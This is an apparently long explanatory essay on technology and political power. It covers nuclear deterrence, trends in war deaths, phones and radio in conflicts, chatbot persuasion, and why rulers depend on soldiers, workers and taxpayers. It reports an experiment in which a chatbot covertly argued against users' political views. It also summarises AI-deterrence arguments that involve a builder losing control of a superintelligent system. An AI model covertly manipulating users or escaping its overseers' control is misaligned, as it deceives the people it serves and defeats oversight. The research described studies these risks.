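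*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because they need large armies to deter attack and still fight long wars. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging, so a greater advantage for the attacker doesn't always make states worse off.

### Nuclear deterrence and luck

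In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both acquired missiles that could survive a surprise attack, many of them hidden in submarines. Each could then destroy the other's cities even after losing its own, so neither could gain by striking first, a situation known as mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear weapons may have kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two superpowers quarrelled over Berlin and Cuba, armed opposing sides in wars across the world and stationed huge armies in Germany, yet they never openly fought each other. Great powers had gone to war in 1914 and 1939 over disputes that were hardly more serious.

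Jackson and Nei doubt that nuclear weapons explain much of the wider peace, since most countries have none and still rarely fight. That is a fair point, although many of those countries have a nuclear-armed ally. Their mathematical result is less relevant to the superpowers, because it assumes that the winner of a war gains more than it loses by fighting, and nuclear weapons prevent that. In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller made a different objection, arguing that after two world wars the great powers had no wish to fight a third, with or without the bomb.

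Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller wars either. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Some theorists think deterrence even encourages such fighting, because each side trusts the other not to escalate.

The argument from luck begins with occasions when deterrence nearly failed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Defenders of deterrence can reply that people behaved carefully because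 they knew how destructive a nuclear war would be. But neither Arkhipov nor Petrov could be sure of the facts, and someone else might have chosen differently.

The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 does not settle the argument. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would be 46%. With a 3% yearly risk, it would be about 10%. The record makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it fits a 1% risk almost as well as a much smaller one.

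### Rules built around the bomb

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons through an institution failed. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to surrender its veto. The American timetable would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, whereas the Soviet timetable would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for cheating.

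The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, placed fewer restrictions on countries that already had nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested one before 1967 could keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

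It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because many members had powerful allies to protect them or had never wanted a bomb. The treaty also preserved a great inequality of power between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Ukraine joined in 1994 as a state without nuclear weapons, after Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, and no institution could make it comply.

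### Is the decline in war real?

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is the best-known defence of the view that violence has declined over the long run. Pinker measures deaths relative to population, and attributes the decline to stronger states, commerce and sympathy for a wider range of people, among other causes. The long absence of war between great powers is an important part of his evidence.

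Wars vary enormously in size. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes a pattern that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the early twentieth century, in which the frequency of wars falls as an inverse power of the number of dead. As an illustration, if 3 in 10 wars that kill at least 10,000 people go on to kill at least 100,000, then under such a law 3 in 10 of those kill at least a million, and 3 in 10 of those kill at least ten million. Nearly 3% of the wars that kill 10,000 people would then kill ten million, which is too large a share to dismiss.

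Long quiet periods can then occur by chance. If large wars broke out at random once every eight years on average, a 64-year period would have a 19% chance of containing five or fewer, instead of the expected eight. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset published a fuller test, based on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the underlying danger of war never changed, and periods as peaceful as the one after 1945 were not unusual. By his estimate, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. The danger may still have fallen, because with so few large wars to count, a real but moderate decline would go undetected for about a century.

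In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller examined how often states started conflicts with countries they had dealings with. He found that the rate tended to rise through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and fell only when the Cold War ended. He also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began. He argues that groups of states that share rules and a leading power keep the peace among their members but clash with rival groups.

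According to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, twice as many as in 2024, including renewed violence between India and Pakistan. Fighting in the 65 conflicts killed about 153,000 people. The program's manager, Therese Pettersson, said in an interview on the American radio station KNAU (2026) that the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for around 62% of those deaths.

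Attacks on civilians killed another 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres in Sudan. Including deaths from fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels, the total was about 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024.

The 153,000 deaths in state conflicts amount to about 2 per 100,000 people. The rate was many times higher in 1950, when the Korean War began, so the world is still far more peaceful than it was then by Pinker's measure. By Braumoeller's measure, though, the improvement that followed the Cold War may be ending.

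### Deterrence between AI powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to lead to a new version of nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one state came close to building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, its rivals might fear permanent domination, or a disaster if the builder lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to build such a system alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

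The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it has been attacked, and an attack is usually easy to recognise. Under this proposal, a state has to attack first, based on a guess about how far its rival's research has got. The rival has a strong reason to hide its progress, so a government could strike too late or in response to a false alarm.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But it warns that the arrangement depends on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage. If developers learned to protect them against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. This could happen if heavy spending on both sides eventually favours those who defend software, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argue it may. A government would then have to let its rival's project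 go ahead or bomb a country that might have nuclear weapons.

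## How phones, radio and social media have reduced and increased violence

Most conflicts that governments fight today are against armed groups inside their own borders. The outcome depends partly on whether rebels can organise in secret and whether their neighbours will inform on them, and cheap communication affects both. Studies of phones, radio and the internet have found that the same technology can increase violence in one place and reduce it in another.

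### Phones and armed groups in Africa

Rebellion is a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each person does better by leaving the work to others. If rebels overthrow a hated government, the people who stayed at home benefit as much as the people who fought. Rebel leaders also have to coordinate units that may be days apart on foot.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, argue that mobile phones let commanders call every unit, which helps them notice sooner who is avoiding the fighting and time ambushes and retreats. Charles Taylor reportedly controlled his commanders this way in Liberia's civil war. Much of rural Africa had never had landlines, so the arrival of a mobile network was a large change.

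One study divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. Phone networks reached 37% of the squares, and 3.3% had violence. In a square that was average in other respects, coverage raised the estimated chance of violence from about 1% to 1.5%.

Phone companies build where people and money are, so covered squares differ from the others in many ways. Pierskalla and Hollenbach also followed the same squares for three years, and violence became about one percentage point more likely after coverage arrived. This comparison rules out permanent features of a place, such as mountains, as the cause, but not a change that came at the same time as the phones, such as a new mine that attracted both a phone company and a militia.

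Their third and least convincing method used the quality of each country's business regulation as an instrumental variable, because better regulation leads to more coverage. By this estimate, coverage raised the chance of violence by 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence. Countries with better regulation also differ in many ways besides phone coverage, and the estimate probably reflects some of those differences.

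### More violence, or more news of it?

The African data on violence came largely from news reports, and journalists hear about a larger share of attacks where people have phones. Suppose armed groups attack 10 of every 100 villages, with or without phone coverage. If reporters learn of 8 of the 10 attacks where there are phones and 4 of the 10 where there are none, phones will seem to double the violence.

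Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared news reports of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with military records, which list almost every attack. He found that international media were more likely to report an attack if it happened within phone coverage. Phones appeared to increase violence when he used only the attacks in the news, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military records.

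No such records exist for the whole of Africa, so Weidmann used an indirect test there. Reporters will hear about a massacre of 20 people whether or not the village has a signal, so an effect that comes from reporting should shrink as attacks become deadlier. Weidmann found this pattern in the African data.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated the problem. They counted only fatal attacks, and found that phones had a weaker effect far from capital cities, where better reporting should have made the most difference. Their later reply, *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias*, found no strong evidence that their result was "wholly an artifact" of reporting, though much of it still could be.

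Newer data give the African finding some support. *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict* (Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth, 2021) followed 32 African countries month by month from 2008 to 2018. The average chance of a conflict event in a square was 0.39% a month, and phone coverage raised the chance in the following month by 0.28 percentage points. The result came mainly from conflicts between non-state groups, such as rival militias. That fits the idea that phones help armed groups organise, but not the more specific idea that they help rebels catch up with the army. The effect was weaker where the economy grew faster. The longer series doesn't remove reporting bias, so the size of the effect in Africa remains uncertain.

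### Why phones reduced attacks in Iraq

At the start of 2004, fewer than one in ten Iraqis lived in an area with mobile phone coverage. Five years later, the country's largest operator, Zain, had more than 10 million subscribers. Insurgents welcomed the new networks. They used phones to set off roadside bombs, left phone masts alone when they attacked power and water supplies, and threatened companies that were slow to build more masts.

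They seem to have misjudged their interests. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared attacks in the 120 days before and after each of 1,859 towers began operating. Some towers brought a signal to new areas, and others added capacity where people already had one. If the company had just built towers where it expected calm, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. After allowing for national trends, Shapiro and Weidmann found a clear fall only around towers that extended coverage, by about 40% of the average level of violence there.

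The data came from military reports of about 169,000 attacks, so gaps in newspaper coverage can't explain the result. Attacks also fell in a ring four kilometres wide around the new coverage, so insurgents had not simply moved nearby. However, they fired slightly more mortars into the covered areas, which they could do from a distance. The estimate was less certain when towers counted as new only if at least 90% of the area they covered was newly covered. In a separate analysis of whole districts, a typical increase in the number of towers reduced attacks in the following month by about 10%, and the effect faded after about two months.

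Phones could have reduced violence by letting American and Iraqi forces track insurgents, and by letting ordinary people inform on insurgents without being seen. Records of both are secret, so Shapiro and Weidmann inferred their effects from where attacks fell. Tracking mainly helps an army catch commanders, who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce attacks across a district but not especially around a new tower. Tips from neighbours should reduce attacks both across the district and around the tower. Attacks fell in both places, and fell most in Sunni areas, where informers had the most to fear from insurgents. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that tips mattered.

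The Taliban in Afghanistan ordered phone companies to switch off towers at night so that villagers could not call the army, and destroyed some towers that stayed on. *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* (Gonzalez, 2022) used a model of how hills block radio waves to compare places that had just enough signal for a call with places that had slightly too little. In 2012, the chance of an attack in a square kilometre was about 4% without coverage and about 2 percentage points lower with it. The difference was larger near roads and villages and in the morning, when civilians were more likely to see what insurgents were doing.

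There are two reasons to be cautious about this study. Gonzalez chose the signal strength that counts as coverage partly because violence visibly dropped at that point, so it is less surprising that he found a drop there. His map also shows where a signal would reach if every tower were on, but local Taliban commanders often had towers switched off. Weidmann, who also used military records from Afghanistan, found no effect.

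### When informers matter more than coordination

Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security* (2015), built a mathematical model to explain why the results differ. In the model, rebels first decide how much violence to commit, and villagers then decide whether to tell the government what they know. Phones make violence easier for the rebels, but they also make it safer for villagers to inform.

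In a simplified version, villagers dislike violence but otherwise don't care who rules them. They stay silent as long as

violence ≤ (chance of punishment × severity of punishment) ÷ value of information

The value of information is how much the government's chance of controlling the area rises if villagers tell it everything. Suppose the severity of punishment is 8, and rebels catch every informer without a phone but only a quarter of those with one. Suppose also that if nobody informed, rebels would commit 6 units of violence without phones and 9 with them.

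| | Strong government | Weak government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Violence villagers tolerate without phones | 10 | 40 |
| Violence villagers tolerate with phones | 2.5 | 10 |
| Actual violence without phones | 6 | 6 |
| Actual violence with phones | 2.5 | 9 |

Under the strong government, rebels with phones could commit 9 units of violence, but villagers would inform on them and the rebels would lose the area four times out of five. The rebels do better by committing only 2.5 units. Under the weak government, villagers gain so little by informing that they tolerate all 9. The same phones therefore cut violence by more than half under the strong government and raise it by half under the weak one. In both cases nobody informs, but under the strong government the threat of informing is enough to restrain the rebels.

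This fits Iraq, where the American military could act on a tip within hours. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had similarly suggested that Africa differed because few African governments ran tip lines or could monitor rebels' calls. But Shapiro and Siegel warn against applying their model to states as weak as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which couldn't control some areas even with perfect information. So the model explains the fall in violence in Iraq better than the rise in Africa.

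Its quantities are also hard to measure consistently across wars, so almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. Bailard (2015) tested two explanations for a link between phones and violence, that phones make organising easier and that they spread shared grievances, and found mixed support for both. Dafoe (2015) argues more generally that even a well-identified effect is the sum of mechanisms that may have opposite effects. An estimate from one war is a poor guide to the next unless researchers know which mechanism was stronger.

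### Radio and control of the transmitter

Whoever runs a radio station can talk to everyone at once, and listeners can't answer. The station's effects should therefore depend more on who runs it than a phone network's do, since a phone lets anyone with a signal talk to anyone else.

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. Their radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. It also told listeners that the government would not punish killers, which gave people a reason to take part even if the propaganda did not change their opinions.

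In some Rwandan villages, hills blocked the signal of a radio station that called for genocide. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares how many people courts later prosecuted for violence in villages with and without reception. It attributes about 51,000 of roughly 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to the station. It estimates that the broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in the villages that received them, and another 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages. This fits perpetrators' accounts that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

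Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive the signal did not necessarily listen. In half of the villages, the signal reached no more than about 10% of the area, and Yanagizawa-Drott had no local data on who listened. Danning also found that reception data did not help the model predict violence in villages left out of the analysis.

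Neither objection refutes the result. A random mismatch between signal and audience usually makes an estimate too small, and a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence might add little to predictions when so much else varies. But the objections make the figure of 51,000 look too precise. The political scientist Scott Straus had argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) pointed out that comparing villages cannot disprove this, because the whole country shared that context.

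Radio has also helped to reduce violence. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) studies the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda that filled its ranks by abducting children and later moved into neighbouring countries. Local stations broadcast appeals to its fighters to come home, including interviews with people who had already left. Armand and colleagues compared areas that the signal reached with areas where hills blocked it, before and after the broadcasts began. Where the messages were more intense, more fighters defected, and there were fewer deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with soldiers.

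The Rwandan and Ugandan broadcasts differed in their audiences as well as their messages. Many of the rebels had been forced to join and may already have wanted to leave. Germany is a cleaner comparison because control of the stations changed while the transmitters and listeners stayed the same.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its side, and support for the Nazis then grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and turned the stations over to Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, radio was increasing the Nazi vote instead. Storm troopers were also terrorising opponents in those weeks, but that alone would not explain why places with better reception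 shifted further towards the Nazis.

Later, Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews to the authorities where antisemitism had a long history, and reduced them where it did not. Danning cites a similar result from the United States, where broadband internet increased racist hate crimes only in areas that were already more racist. Control of a medium gives its owner influence over people who are already receptive to the message, but it can backfire with others.

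### Protest, trust and censorship online

Phones help both armed groups and peaceful crowds organise. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable for phone coverage, because lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of networks. Phones increased protest mainly during economic downturns, by helping people act together on discontent they already had. People with coverage reacted more strongly to bad economic conditions and were more likely to join in when others nearby were protesting.

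The mobile internet also changes what people know about their rulers. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G networks, the first to make mobile browsing practical for most users. As 3G spread, approval of governments fell, partly because people learned about real corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt.

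Approval of the government fell only where it did not censor the internet, and fell most where it controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. A ruler can therefore avoid much of this loss by censoring the new medium too. In Europe, the spread of 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for populist opposition parties, but not for other opposition parties.

Social media had mixed effects even within one country. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied VK, Russia's largest social network. Its founder, Pavel Durov, recruited early users among fellow students in St Petersburg, so VK spread first to the towns those students came from. The study compared these towns with the home towns of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK's reach raised attendance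 at the 2011 protests by 19%. VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have helped protesters mainly by making coordination easier, not by turning people against the regime.

The people who gained from VK in 2011 did not control it for long. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left in 2014, saying that he had refused to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters and that the Kremlin's allies now controlled the company. Governments have also responded to protests in other ways. Egypt cut off mobile phones during the 2011 uprising, though its president still fell within weeks. Chinese officials have bought facial recognition systems after protests.

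Easier coordination and contact with like-minded people can also lead to violence against minorities. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. This link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that Facebook contributed to the attacks and that these towns were not simply more hostile to begin with.

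### Persuasion by chatbot

An AI chatbot combines features of radio and the phone. One company can decide what the chatbot tells millions of people, as a broadcaster can, but each person talks to it privately, and it can respond to their objections.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

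Covert influence seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade.

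Part of that gap may arise because a conversation about one policy can contain more argument than weeks of passing remarks. The result also concerns a single issue on which people already had a view. A chatbot might have more influence over subjects its users have never thought about. Still, the result is some evidence against the fear that a company could secretly reshape its users' politics a little at a time.

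A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 40 million people vote in an election and a quarter of them use the same chatbot. If the chatbot shifted its users' opinions by 1 percentage point and the shift carried over fully into votes, which is a generous assumption, it would change 100,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but few others. The chatbot's owner would also risk a scandal if anyone discovered the manipulation.

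Open persuasion is far more powerful, but it is harder to monopolise, because people have to agree to the conversation and a rival campaign can use AI to argue the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier experiment, tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and it made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If many groups can train a persuasive model, the advantage goes to whoever controls access to the audience, for example by deciding which side a popular chatbot will argue for and which it will refuse. Whoever controlled the German stations in 1933 had this advantage, because the opposition could not reply on air.

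Persuasion experiments also leave out some of what made earlier technologies powerful. RTLM's listeners knew that their neighbours were hearing the same promise of impunity. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone can't tell what it says to others, so a chatbot is less suited to telling a crowd that it is safe to act. But its operator can read what users write, which no radio station could do. Someone who asks for help planning a strike gives the operator the kind of information that American forces in Iraq had to get from intercepted calls and informers. A government that can demand those conversations benefits even if the chatbot never changes anyone's mind.

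## Why rulers have depended on soldiers, taxpayers and workers

A government that reads its citizens' messages still needs people to arrest suspects. It also needs soldiers, taxpayers to fund them, and workers to keep the trains running. If enough of these people refuse, the government has to give way or fall, so they can ask for things like a vote or a pension in return. Technology changes how many of them a ruler needs, and AI could reduce the number sharply if it replaces human labour.

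People a ruler needs can bargain only if they can refuse together and if forcing them would hurt the ruler more than making a concession. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people but gave them no rights, because they could punish anyone who refused to work and made it very hard to organise.

### Soldiers and the size of armies

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the best-known version of this argument for soldiers in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in war. A city of 100,000 people that relies on 500 armoured horsemen has a ratio of 0.5%, while a city of the same size that relies on 15,000 rowers and foot soldiers has a ratio of 15%. Andreski expected inequality to be lower in the second city, because it would be dangerous for its rulers to antagonise so many armed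 people. A Greek writer of the fifth century BC had already explained Athenian democracy this way, pointing out that the poor rowed the city's warships.

Andreski thought that all other power ultimately rests on the ability to use violence, according to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005). He feared that better transport and the growing superiority of armies over unarmed people would make it fairly easy for one state to hold down the whole world.

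The ratio doesn't measure how an army recruits its soldiers. Russia conscripted peasants from the early eighteenth century, and many of them were serfs who gained no political rights by serving. The sociologist Yagil Levy argues that groups differ in how well they can turn military service into rights in civilian life.

Before railways, an army of millions would have starved because soldiers had to live mostly off the surrounding farms. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they soon ate everything nearby. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured how much railways changed this in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a 2012 working paper published in 2014. They collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and focused on the years when those powers were at war.

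| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found that the share of people under arms was about 2 percentage points higher after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Historians often date the mass army to the French Revolution of 1789, when France called on the whole nation to fight, but Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in army size after 1789 when they compared each country with its own past. Even in France, the revolutionary army of 1794 took 2.7% of the population, compared with more than 15% in the First World War.

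Countries with longer railways also had larger armies. Earlier research found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise railways without building more of them, which is evidence against the explanation that governments planning for war built more track. Comparing Britain's army and navy is another check, because trains help armies much more. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by more than 1,200%, though trench warfare also needed more soldiers than sailors.

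After 1970, the share of people in the military fell by about 2 percentage points, back to roughly its level before railways. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to precise long-range weapons such as cruise missiles. Their evidence for this is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Autonomous weapons could reduce the need for soldiers much further.

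### What soldiers got in return

Longer railways also made governments more likely to adopt universal conscription, under which the rich could no longer buy their way out of service. If Andreski was right, voting rights should have spread as well.

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested this on countries where some men still lacked the vote, using data from the early nineteenth century onwards. In a typical year without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the vote to more men was about 1.5%, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave all adult men the vote in 1918. In 1917, Canada extended the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers.

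Such a link has two possible explanations. Governments may have offered the vote as a fair exchange for risking one's life, or they may have feared a revolt by men with military training. If they feared a revolt, they should also have made broader reforms, such as introducing elected government, especially just after a war, when the soldiers came home. Ingesson and colleagues found no such pattern, which favours the fair-exchange explanation. They also found no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. The 11.9% figure is imprecise because their data contain only 47 extensions of the vote, and only some of those came in wartime.

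A vote is also worth little if the parliament has no power. Germany gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, after a war fought with conscripts, but its parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. Rulers can also reward soldiers with things other than the vote. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that elites won over their conscripts partly by providing public services and partly by teaching them to identify with the nation.

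Mass armies seem to have raised taxes on the rich more than wider voting rights did. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that people demanded heavier taxes on the rich because the state was already asking the poor to risk their lives. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, they compared how inheritance tax rates changed from 1816 to 2000 in countries that did and did not mobilise for mass war. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes, and little evidence that wider voting rights did.

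In a sample of up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to block them. The rich expect to lose property in a war, so they push for their taxes to be cut just as conscripts push for them to be raised.

When armies shrank after 1970, governments did not take the vote away. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither narrowed its franchise. Rights can therefore survive for decades after the need that helped produce them has gone. But those governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so these cases offer limited reassurance about AI, which could replace citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers.

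### Why an elite might give away the vote

Giving poor people the vote lets them tax the rich, so an elite facing unrest might prefer to hand out some money and keep control. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that such payments often fail to end the unrest because the poor have no reason to believe they will continue.

In a hypothetical country, 90 workers each earn 10 a year and 10 landowners each earn 210. The landowners hold all political power and pay no tax. This year a bad harvest and a mutinous army make a successful revolt possible, but the opportunity will not return. A revolt would destroy more than half of the economy and leave each worker with 14 a year. The landowners could instead tax all incomes at 30% and share the money equally among everyone, which would give each worker 16. They cannot go above 30%, because people would start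 hiding their income.

| Outcome | Each worker's income over ten years | Each landowner's income over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 2,100 |
| Revolt | 140 | 0 |
| Transfers this year only | 106 | 2,046 |
| Workers get the vote | 160 | 1,560 |

The landowners would like to make transfers for one year and then stop. They may promise to continue for ten, but the workers know that nothing will force the landowners to keep that promise once the danger has passed. One year of transfers brings a worker only 106 over the decade, compared with 140 from a revolt, so the workers revolt. If the workers have the vote, they can set the tax every year. They then expect 160, so they don't revolt, and the landowners keep most of their income.

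If the workers could revolt every year, the landowners would have to keep paying them, because stopping would bring a revolt at once. This makes the landowners' promise to pay believable. A tax of 20% would give each worker 14 a year, just enough to match what a revolt offers, and leave each landowner with 174. The landowners prefer this to democracy, which would leave each of them with 156 a year. A permanently strong workers' movement may therefore win money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

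The prediction is less clear between the two extremes. If workers expect to gain the right to vote in the next crisis, they may accept a temporary payment in this one, so the elite can sometimes delay granting it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to this part of their model.

Britain is their main historical case. Rural workers rioted across southern England in 1830, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament the next year that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

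### How well the theory fits

Grey's reform doesn't fit the simple model well. In the model, a partial extension of the vote is no use unless it gives the poor a majority, but the reform left about 23 million people without a vote and only 813,000 with one. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848 and removed it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Finally, the model leaves out the collective action problem by assuming that revolutionaries can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who didn't take part.

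The theory is hard to test because it depends on how much elites feared a revolt, which nobody recorded. Riots are a poor measure of that fear, since a recession might cause both riots and reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked instead at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could frighten a government even if there was no unrest at home. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, such events tended to come before extensions of the vote. This is better evidence than a count of local riots, but a revolution next door can also spread democratic ideas, so fear may not be the only explanation.

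More recent transitions to democracy often happened for other reasons. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined transitions between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor over wealth in just over half.

The theory also holds that democracy leads to redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But the First World War falls between those dates, and Scheve and Stasavage's results suggest that mass mobilisation explains much of the increase in taxes on the rich.

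Workers can also put pressure on a government without threatening a revolution. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected a proposal to give all men the vote, and workers responded with a general strike. Within a week parliament reversed its decision, although it gave extra votes to men with property or education. The number of voters rose about tenfold.

Timothy Mitchell, in *Carbon Democracy* (2011), argues that coal made such strikes unusually powerful. Thousands of miners and railway workers handled a country's fuel and could stop the supply at a few points. Oil needs fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and it moves through pipelines or in tankers that can change course. Mitchell's argument rests on historical cases, so it is hard to say how much of labour's political strength came from coal.

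### Oil and the need for taxpayers

Merchants can hide their money from a ruler who wants to tax them, or move it abroad. Many European rulers therefore called assemblies and gave them a say over taxes, which made people more willing to pay. Cereal farmers, whose grain was easy to seize, had less to bargain with. Oil is even easier for a state to capture. It stays in one place, a small workforce can extract it, and a government can hire foreigners to do the work.

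The political resource curse is the theory that a state living on income from natural resources such as oil becomes less accountable because it needs its citizens less. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), tested it on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

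Ross proposed three reasons and found some support for each. Oil lets a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in how they are governed. It also pays for police and soldiers who can suppress people who still make that demand. And oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the skilled jobs and independent organisations that strengthened demands for democracy elsewhere.

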